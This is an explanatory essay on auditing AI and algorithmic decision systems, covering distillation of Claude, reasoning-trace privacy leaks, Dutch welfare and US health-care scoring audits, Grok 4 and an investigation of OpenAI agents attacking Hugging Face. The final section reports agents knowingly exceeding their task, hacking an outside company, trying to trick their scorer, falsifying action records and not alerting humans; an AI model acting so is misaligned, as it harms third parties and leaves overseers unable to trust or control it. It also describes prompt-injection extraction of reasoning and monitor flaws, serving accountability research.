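Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek openly did with its R1 model. A chain of thought is especially useful for distillation because it gives the model being trained a worked solution as well as an answer.

OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of o1, its first reasoning model, from the start. According to Asimov's Addendum, it did so partly to stop competitors from distilling the model. OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. If so, hiding o1's reasoning did not prevent distillation. DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full. Users liked this, and it put pressure on Western companies to be more open.

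The most detailed accusation came a year after R1, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek's prompts allegedly asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Moonshot allegedly tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning later in its campaign.

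Anthropic bases its attribution on internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. It describes its confidence as high, but the announcement does not include the underlying records, and Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it competes with these companies and defends export controls in the same announcement. Distillation certainly works, but it is much less clear how much these three companies gained from Claude, or how much of the gain came from reasoning. Most of the alleged traffic was about coding and using software tools, and Anthropic gives no separate count of attempts to obtain reasoning.

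By then, Anthropic had replaced the raw reasoning with summaries in its Claude 4 models. Hiding the reasoning makes distillation harder, but rivals can still train on answers or ask a model to write new reasoning. Anthropic has responded with software that looks for such requests.

These defences could hinder auditors. Anthropic lists huge volume, repetitive structure and a narrow subject as signs of distillation, and a swap test sends thousands of nearly identical loan applications. An auditor working openly from one account would look different from hundreds of coordinated accounts, but she would be wise to arrange access beforehand. Companies also have much less commercial reason to withhold reasoning from her than from the public, because a few thousand loan decisions, read in confidence, would be of little use for building a rival model. Asimov's Addendum argues for graded access, with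 full reasoning for businesses in critical fields and enough data for researchers and regulators to do their work.

### Personal data in the reasoning

The model's chain of thought in the electrician's case may contain her income, her debts and her last three addresses, which is not a problem if she is the only reader. But a chain of thought can also contain information that the model correctly withheld from its answer, and anyone who reads the reasoning will see it.

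In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented profiles of 20 people, each with 26 details such as age and health conditions. A model acting as a personal assistant had to decide whether to share a detail in a given situation, such as booking a restaurant. The researchers told it to replace personal details in its reasoning with placeholders. Most of the eight reasoning models did so in fewer than 1% of their chains of thought, and the best, DeepSeek-R1, in about 5%. Depending on the model, between 19% and 78% of the chains of thought contained at least one real detail. Often the model repeated the detail it had to decide about, for example by writing that the user was 34 before refusing to give her age.

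Hiding the chain of thought did not fully stop the leak, because an average of 5.6% of answers still included some of the reasoning. An attacker could also make the models repeat their reasoning by inserting an instruction into the input. In about a quarter of cases, this revealed at least one detail that a similar attack on the prompt had not.

When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the models' answers protected private data about 10 percentage points more often, but private data appeared in their reasoning about 12 points more often. Replacing the private details in the reasoning before the model wrote its answer improved the privacy of answers by 3 points on average, but it also made models 8 points less likely to share information they should have shared.

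Green and colleagues tested only open-weight models, mostly with single questions about invented people, but later work found the same weakness with other models and tasks. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested models with confidential records about third parties. Protected information appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies, depending on the model. The larger Gemma 4 model had the 3% rate, so severe leakage is not inevitable. Switching on reasoning in Qwen3 8B cut the share of answers that leaked information from 55% to 42%, but 65% of replies leaked it in the reasoning, the answer or both. Instructing the models to keep personal data out of their reasoning made no significant difference for any of them.

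The effect of reasoning on leaks varies. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between AI agents, found that the reasoning versions of Qwen models leaked more than the ordinary ones, but its results for the 4B pair suggest that other factors also affect how much a model leaks.

Removing names and religions from the bank's records before an audit would protect applicants, but it would also delete the only passages that might show the model using a surname or religion as a reason. The auditor would need to see the unredacted text under a duty of confidentiality, and she could redact it before publishing anything.

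### Applicants who learn the deciding factors

If the bank discloses what its model rewards, applicants can change those things without becoming any likelier to repay. It makes financial sense to alter a factor when the expected gain exceeds the cost:

Δp × V > c

Here Δp is the rise in the chance of approval, V is what the loan is worth to the applicant, and c is the cost of the change, including the risk of getting caught.

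Suppose the bank in the invented example approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. The electrician scores 0.41. According to the explanation, her short time at her address lowered her score by 0.09 and her irregular income lowered it by 0.12. Removing either penalty would get her the loan if the rest of her score stayed the same, which such explanations don't guarantee. The loan is worth $2,000 to her.

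| Change | Cost | Gain minus cost | More likely to repay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| List her parents' address, where she no longer lives | $50 | $1,950 | No |
| Build up steady monthly contracts | $1,200 | $800 | Yes |
| Take a salaried job | $5,000 | −$3,000 | Yes |

Listing a false address is the applicant's best option unless the bank checks addresses and the risk of a fraud charge makes lying less attractive. If many applicants lie, time at an address becomes a less informative factor. Suppose 800 settled applicants default at a rate of 5% and 200 recent movers at 15%. If 100 of the movers list an old address, the group that appears settled grows to 900 people, of whom 55, or 6.1%, will default. The movers who answered truthfully are still penalized for having moved recently.

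However, some changes that disclosure encourages are real improvements. Another invented applicant in the paper by Hinns and colleagues learns that she needs a higher income and two more years of work. She gets a raise, reapplies two years later and gets the loan. She has changed what the lender cares about, although the lender hid that being a man would also have been enough. The electrician's steady contracts are similar. Keeping the factors secret would prevent some false addresses but would also leave honest applicants guessing what to improve. A better response is to verify the factors that are easy to fake, or to give them less weight. The bank may also lose little by dropping address history if it mostly identifies recent immigrants.

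When a language model assesses applications, the cheapest thing for an applicant to change may be the wording. In the swap tests described earlier, flawless English raised Gemma 3 12B's loan approvals by 3.5 percentage points. For a loan worth $2,000 to the applicant, that is an expected gain of $70, and having another language model polish the application costs almost nothing. This preference rarely appeared in the model's reasoning, so applicants are more likely to discover such factors by experimenting or reading published audit results than by reading the reasoning itself.

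### Edits that install a preference

The edit that removed racial preferences from hiring models moved their activations to a neutral midpoint. Someone with access to the weights could instead move the activations to one side and create a preference. The experiment with the "expertise" direction showed how strongly moving activations can sway hiring decisions. A government or company might use the same kind of edit to make a model more favorable to a ruling party or less likely to discuss its critics.

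Ordinary training can also give a model a political preference, such as the bias towards Russia's interests that researchers planted in some of the *AuditBench* models. Anthropic claims that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and infers that the purpose was probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer users away from such subjects. If so, this would be censorship through training data rather than an edit to a model's internals. None of these studies documents anyone editing a model's internals for propaganda.

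The developer of a closed model can make such an edit, and so can anyone who hosts an open-weight model for others, but a customer who rents a closed model cannot. A clumsy edit may damage the model's other abilities or make its answers noticeably odd. With an open-weight model, outsiders can compare the hosted files with the original, but they should also put the same questions to both versions, because the host can alter activations while the model runs without changing the weights. A closed model has no public original. Outsiders can still ask it matching questions about different governments or parties, but they can't tell from a difference in the answers whether it came from an edit, the training data or the developer's instructions.

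### Pressure to tidy the reasoning

Developers have reasons to clean up a chain of thought before anyone sees it, since it can leak secrets, contain offensive remarks or help competitors. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) warns that penalising a model for unwanted reasoning can teach it to hide its intent. It suggests leaving the raw text alone and using a separate model to summarise or clean it for users.

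That arrangement preserves the evidence only for people who can read the original. It also gives the developer a respectable reason to remove almost anything, including a remark about the electrician's surname.

An auditor with confidential access to both the raw reasoning and the summaries could check whether the summaries leave out mentions of a surname as a reason. She would take a random sample of 300 cases in which the raw reasoning gives such a reason. If the summary kept it in every case, she could be 95% confident that the summariser drops such remarks less than 1% of the time.

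## Decision systems whose workings were exposed

Outsiders have also examined systems that organisations used on real people. Two Dutch cities scored people on welfare, American hospitals scored patients, and a bank decided who could get a new Apple-branded credit card. All four cases involved conventional statistical models, which turn a fixed list of facts about a person into a score without writing any reasoning. The fifth case is Grok 4, a reasoning model from Elon Musk's company xAI, whose users noticed a problem in the text it displayed.

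### The model that Rotterdam handed over

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their supposed risk of fraud. In an average year, the city investigated the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. Some only had to send in documents, while investigators searched the homes of others. People could lose their benefits over small errors.

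Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists who worked on the story with the magazine WIRED, took nearly two years to get everything they needed. In response to a records request, Rotterdam released the source code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and later the trained model. It withheld the training data on privacy grounds and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts contained the real data, row by row, without names. The city called this a mistake and asked the journalists to delete the data. They decided to wait until after publication to do so.

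The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each of which sorted people using up to nine questions about them. It drew on 315 facts, including caseworkers' remarks on people's appearance. The journalists tested each fact in two ways, counting the top 10% of scores as high risk. First they compared real groups, such as parents and non-parents. Then they made two copies of the data, such as one in which everyone was a parent and one in which nobody was, and scored both. The second method is the swap test from the loan example, and it is easier here because this kind of model always gives the same output for the same input.

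The two methods can give different results. Parents' share of the high-risk group was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. When the journalists changed only parenthood, the factor for people with one child was 1.09, so most of the gap probably came from other facts that go with having children. Changing only gender had a clearer effect, making a high score 1.25 times as likely for women as for men. Changing everyone's Dutch from good to poor made a high score about 2.2 times as likely. When the journalists combined several traits, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be in the high-risk group.

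Age affected the scores most, and young people scored highest. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample, so the model had very little basis for scoring them.

The model was also not very accurate. The city's own evaluation found it 50% more accurate than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken a rule, intentionally or not. If the city measured accuracy as the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model's figure was about 31%.

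The journalists could not show that the model made more mistakes about women or people with poor Dutch, because the city withheld the record of who had broken the rules. A group can score higher because it breaks rules more often, or because investigators checked it more closely in the past. The data also overstated everyone's risk, since about half the people in it were recorded as rule-breakers.

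Rotterdam accepted the findings and told the journalists that its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the model's variables four times without removing the bias. The code included a script for checking whether the model singled out people by gender, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021. According to WIRED's account, which the Pulitzer Center republished, the city acted after government-backed auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data risked biased results. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) instead credits the journalists' investigation with forcing the suspension, but the journalists did not publish until March 2023.

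### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid the mistakes of earlier ones. The model would pick out new welfare applications worth investigating, which caseworkers did at the time. It used 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and the number of addresses on file, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to individual facts. It consulted outside experts, who approved, and a council representing welfare recipients, which told the city to drop the project.

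When Lighthouse Reports asked for the documents in early 2023, the city complied at once. Privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for each group. The journalists had to trust these totals. They saw no sign of tampering, although the city could not reproduce some of its earlier results exactly.

The published percentages for the first version of the model work out as follows for 1,000 applicants from each group.

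| | Dutch citizens | Non-Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Flagged wrongly | 137 | 177 |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Three of the four rows suggest a bias against foreigners, but the third row suggests a bias against the Dutch, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the second row, so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch applicants, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one.

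Closing the gap in one row can widen it in another. If the city had not flagged 40 of the 177 non-Dutch applicants and had changed nothing else, the second row would have been equal. But wrong flags would then have made up only 28% of all flags for non-Dutch applicants, even further from the 39.6% for Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed. When one group has more applications that merit investigation, no imperfect model can equalise every measure at once, but a more accurate model can narrow several gaps together.

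The city corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Applications that had merited investigation counted for less if they came from non-Western applicants and for more if they came from Western ones. The city did the reverse for applications that had not merited investigation. The retrained model wrongly flagged the two groups about equally often.

The first version of the model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and the correction also widened that gap. This probably happened because the model did not use nationality, so retraining could help migrants only by changing the weight of the 15 facts it did use. Giving less weight to a fact common among migrants meant giving more to others, some of which may be common among parents. The city later said it had not checked whether applicants had children.

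In the summer of 2023, the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences for applicants. The bias now ran the other way, and the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Some of this could be chance. A 22% higher rate could mean, for example, that the model wrongly flagged 98 of 800 women and 80 of 800 men, and a difference of that size can easily arise by luck.

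Smart Check's other failures are easier to explain than its reversed bias. It was supposed to reduce investigations but increased them, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold too low, which would have been easy to fix.

The project team wanted another year or so of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023 because of the model's bias. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Caseworkers resumed the screening, although the city's own analysis had found that they also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. The city promised a report on human bias in the process and then postponed it several times.

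### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Amsterdam kept sensitive facts out of its model, but a model that doesn't use race can still disadvantage one race if it predicts the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed this in a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, programs of this kind scored about 200 million people a year.

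The researchers got their data from a large academic hospital that used the program, not from the manufacturer. They had the scores, the insurance data behind them and the medical records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients. At the score where the program automatically selected patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

The program did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, those costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. To explain the gap, the researchers point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, lower trust in the health system, and the way doctors treat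 Black patients.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how accurate cost predictions produce the gap. Suppose each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending for a White patient and $2,000 for a Black patient. A White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five then both have a predicted cost of $10,000, so they get the same score.

Obermeyer and colleagues found the racial gap only when they compared the program's scores with how ill patients were. Changing a patient's recorded race to see whether the score changed would have revealed nothing, because the program did not use race as an input. Comparing predicted with actual costs would have made the program look fair. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black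 share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers also trained three models of their own on the same kinds of data, again without race. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group in the model that predicted total costs, 21.0% in the model that predicted avoidable costs, such as those from emergency visits, and 26.7% in the model that predicted chronic conditions.

Doctors had the final say on most enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if doctors had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

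The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Among patients with the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. In a test, a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When Obermeyer and colleagues published, they were working unpaid with the company to build such a change into a future version.

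### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users noticed that when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, the reasoning displayed with the answer sometimes included a search for Musk's posts. The independent AI researcher Simon Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking which side the model supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, in one word. The displayed text suggested that Musk's stance could provide context "given his influence". The searches returned ten web pages and nineteen posts, and the answer was "Israel".

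When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of "you", Grok gave a long comparison of both sides. Users reported that Grok also searched for Musk's views on abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best kind of mango, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). These individual examples don't show how often the model searched for Musk's views.

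A record of a model's search is better evidence than the reason the model gives for its answer, because the search is something the model did. The record still doesn't prove that Musk's posts determined the answer. Proving that would require comparing the model's answers with and without access to the posts.

Willison looked for the cause in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives its model, and found no mention of Musk. He guessed that the model linked itself to xAI, and xAI to Musk. The company gave much the same explanation on 15 July. It said that when someone asked the model what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked up what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company.

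xAI added an instruction that responses should come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok, and it published the change. Two days before, it had said that a fix to the model itself was in the works. The new instruction came within a week of the release, but it may be a weak repair, as anti-bias instructions were in the hiring tests. It could stop the visible searches without removing a leaning towards Musk's views that the model had picked up in training.

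A related instruction told the model not to search the web for its own identity or preferences. A second post by Willison (2025) records that xAI soon strengthened this instruction by adding the words "even when asked".

### An inspection that found no discrimination

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was twenty times his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple reported a similar gap. Customer service could not explain the difference, and more people began to suspect that the algorithm discriminated against women.

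Married couples make an imperfect swap test because spouses usually differ in more than their sex. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes couples in which only one spouse was named on the mortgage, or one had several credit cards and the other had only one.

The department read several thousand pages of records and interviewed people who had complained. It also obtained data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants from Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions. Its statisticians used regression, a method for estimating the effect of one factor while holding others constant. They found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. The bank also gave the department its reasons for each complainant's result, such as debts, income or missed payments, and none was unlawful.

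With that many applicants, chance is unlikely to have hidden a sizeable gap. If half were women and the bank approved about half of each sex, even a difference of half a percentage point would stand out clearly. But the department did not publish its estimates, so outsiders can't check how similar the outcomes for men and women were, or exactly which characteristics it held constant.

The second omission matters more. The hospital program looked fair in a comparison of patients with equal predicted costs, but unfair in a comparison of patients who were equally ill. In lending, a woman may have a thinner credit history because the mortgage is in her husband's name, and comparing her only with men who have equally thin histories hides that disadvantage. The department acknowledges that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when a lender complies with the law. It found that the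 bank didn't treat women worse than men with similar files, which doesn't establish that women had equal access to credit.

It did fault the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency. Within days of the complaints, long before the investigation ended, Goldman Sachs had raised both wives' limits to match their husbands' and dropped a rule that made customers wait six months before appealing. The women got their higher limits because of publicity rather than any finding of discrimination. Later, Apple's website began to explain which data the bank used, and a new programme offered some rejected applicants steps towards approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had joined the programme and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

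### What each discovery required

| Case | Who saw what | Main result | Owner's response | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Journalists: model, code, training data | Poor Dutch made a high score about 2.2 times as likely | Accepted the findings | The city had already suspended the model in 2021 |
| Amsterdam | Journalists: model, and group totals computed by the city | After correction, the bias reversed in the pilot | Had found most of the problems itself | Pilot ended in 2023; caseworkers resumed screening |
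| Hospital program | Academics: scores, inputs, medical records | 4.8 chronic conditions against 3.8 at the same score | Confirmed the result | A new target cut the bias by 84% in a test |
| Grok 4 | Users: displayed reasoning and searches | The model looked up Musk's views before some answers | Confirmed and explained it | A new instruction within days |
| Apple Card | Regulator: company records, data on nearly 400,000 applicants | No unlawful discrimination found | Explained individual decisions | Quicker appeals, clearer information |

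None of these results depended on reading a model's internals. The journalists in Rotterdam had the whole model, but in their main tests they only fed it altered inputs and recorded the scores, which they could also have done with unlimited black-box access. They did need the list of inputs to know what to alter, and the leaked data to have realistic profiles to alter.

Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know what the program predicted and how ill the patients were. Casper and colleagues would class most of that as outside-the-box access. Amsterdam had deliberately chosen a readable model, but nobody could tell from reading it that the bias would reverse. The reversal became clear from counting the wrong flags. The Apple Card inquiry also relied on outcome data and on a regulator's power to demand it.

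Only the Grok 4 problem came to light through displayed reasoning. If the screen had shown only a one-word answer, users would have had little reason to suspect that Grok had searched for Musk's posts. But that case involved a chatbot's opinions, and the crucial evidence was an unusual search displayed on screen. No one in these cases found a small bias in decisions, like the surname effect, by reading a chain of thought.

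### Which cases become public

Five cases can't show how common such flaws are, partly because of how they came to light. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave it that level of access. Even there, key information came out by accident (Feathers, 2023, *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*). Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had worked hard on fairness and had something to show. The owners who refused may have worse systems than these two cities, or they may just have had more cautious legal advice.

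Failures also make better stories than clean results, so they are probably published more often. Suppose outsiders inspect 100 systems and 10 have a serious flaw. If half of the flawed systems and one in twenty of the sound ones are written up, readers will see five failures and four or five clean results. They might conclude that about half of such systems are flawed, when only one in ten is.

Corrections made without publicity are the hardest to count. The New York department regularly examines the lending of every state-chartered bank. In the year before its Apple Card report, it found and corrected faults at other institutions, including poor training and too much staff discretion over loans. It didn't name those institutions in the report, which it published after a famous complaint about Apple Card. Rotterdam mentioned its four attempts to fix its variables in a reply to journalists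 who were asking about a model it no longer used.

The same problem makes it difficult to judge what exposure achieves. Both Dutch cities had stopped using their models before the journalists published, so publication can't have caused them to stop, though the prospect of it may have. Groot Wassink later told the city council that he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him for it.

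## What outside investigators saw inside AI companies in 2026

Grok's users saw only what xAI displayed, but in the summer of 2026, three outside researchers went to OpenAI's offices and read the raw reasoning of AI agents that had broken into another company's computers. An agent is a language model that works on a task on its own, running commands and reading the results, sometimes for days.

### The attack on Hugging Face

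In early July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. ExploitGym's designers intended every task to be solvable, but they estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some found a place where they could leave messages for one another.

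In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI said it did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

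Hugging Face could see only what the agents did on its systems. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own agents were responsible.

### Seven questions and six days

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed with OpenAI on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. METR had already published questions similar to the first six, and OpenAI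 asked for the seventh.

The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. It also stopped at 13 July, although agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that date. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The New York Times that the breach of OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity. According to the Times report, which The Indian Express republished, OpenAI dictated the agreement's terms.

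OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days and then asked them back twice, for six days in all. They could study the agents' logs only at OpenAI's offices. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts with the raw reasoning and about 1.2 million entries from the message board, most of them fragments of files. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

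OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. In return, the investigators could tell readers whether the removals mattered. They state that, apart from the removals marked in the text, OpenAI cut nothing important to their conclusions. Their private report to the company had more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. Wijk and colleagues explain in a footnote that OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed thirty in the public version, so they paraphrased others.

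### What the reasoning added

Investigators could have learned from the board messages alone that the agents were cooperating, and from the action logs what the agents took. The reasoning was most useful for understanding why the agents acted and what they knew.

OpenAI first said publicly that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of the 100, 97 wrote about getting access to, or information about, the program that would grade them (the scorer), and 89 wrote about finding solutions or records of other attempts. The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions for about 30. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Downloading a private dataset looks the same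 in a log under either motive, but the fix depends on the motive. Securing the solutions would do little to stop agents that have impossible tasks and want to fool the scorer.

OpenAI had the same reasoning records when it gave its first account, but it was still early in its inquiry, and such records are of little use until someone has had time to read them.

The reasoning also showed that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the task's scope, but decided to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions could not distinguish them from agents that mistook Hugging Face for part of the exercise. The check for this covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, but found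 no agent that had concluded the attack was allowed. Scruples occasionally changed what agents did. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a proposal to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering.

No agent alerted a human. A log would show that too, but the reasoning also shows that agents hardly ever considered it. A search of all the transcripts found three to six in which an agent did, and one of those agents dropped the idea because reporting exposed passwords was not its task. Even if the search missed nine out of ten cases, the true number would be 30 to 60 out of 1,300, which is still under 5%.

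The evidence on deception is less certain. At least a fifth of the agents expressed interest in tampering with records of their own actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the written reasoning was always about tricking the automated scorer, which the agents wrongly believed would read their transcripts. Reasoning about hiding from humans was rare and weak.

An agent that meant to deceive people without writing it down would leave the same trace as one with no such intent, just as a loan model can be swayed by religion and never mention it. The text deserves more weight here for two reasons. First, planning an attack over several days is too long a task to do without writing, unlike assessing a short loan application. Second, the agents wrote openly about cheating and getting past automated security checks, and they showed little interest in altering their reasoning. One supposed that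 its thoughts might not be logged at all. The investigators say their searches could still have missed a few well-hidden exceptions.

### Credulous readers and falsified records

Most of the transcripts were very long, and many ran to several million tokens. If each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need more than 32 years to read 1,300 of them at 250 words a minute, 2,000 hours a year. The three investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI and produced over a thousand pages of analysis.

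Those readers made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. The readers tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and Wijk told The New York Times that the result was "very credulous". Greenblatt wrote in August that their output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the mistakes. They add that the model doing the reading had taken part in the attack, and that they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

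Better instructions helped somewhat, which fits the finding by Park's team that AI readers caught far more omissions when told what kinds of error to look for. But the errors were probably not random. A reader that sympathises with its subject will slant every anecdote in the same direction, so more anecdotes do not cancel the bias. Counts of messages and participants are less affected than descriptions of what particular agents were trying to do.

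Agents had also falsified one or more of their recorded actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a well-made forgery is designed to be hard to find.

A record of actions, such as Grok's displayed search, is usually better evidence than a stated reason. But in this case agents had tampered with the record, and their reasoning sometimes confirmed it, as when one agent wrote with satisfaction that its test had worked. The investigators could also use the message board as a check, because they could trace a message to the agent that wrote it. They drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action behind each. Based on the results and the gaps in individual transcripts, they concluded that they had slightly over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

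### What METR had asked for

Shortly after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones. In a May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

According to The Decoder, METR wanted an inquiry to establish what happened, what caused it (including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour), and whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause. Investigators would need to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and permission to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough inquiries, METR suggested retraining a model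 without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. It thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

The OpenAI inquiry was of the narrower kind, giving investigators access to transcripts and interviews but not to the main model or the training data. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This training might explain why so many agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but the agreed scope did not allow the investigators to pursue it. They could therefore describe the agents' reasoning but not explain how OpenAI had come to produce it.

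### From one inquiry to standing agreements

METR had already read raw reasoning in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol through an interface that returned it (METR, 2026). METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published post. A test of that kind could not have revealed the message board. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that checks on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

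Another review, which began before the Hugging Face inquiry and overlapped with it, gave outside investigators more access. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood reviewed the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. They could examine internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff, according to *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified this.

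Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Anthropic made an agreement with METR in October. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Goodfire and Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers.

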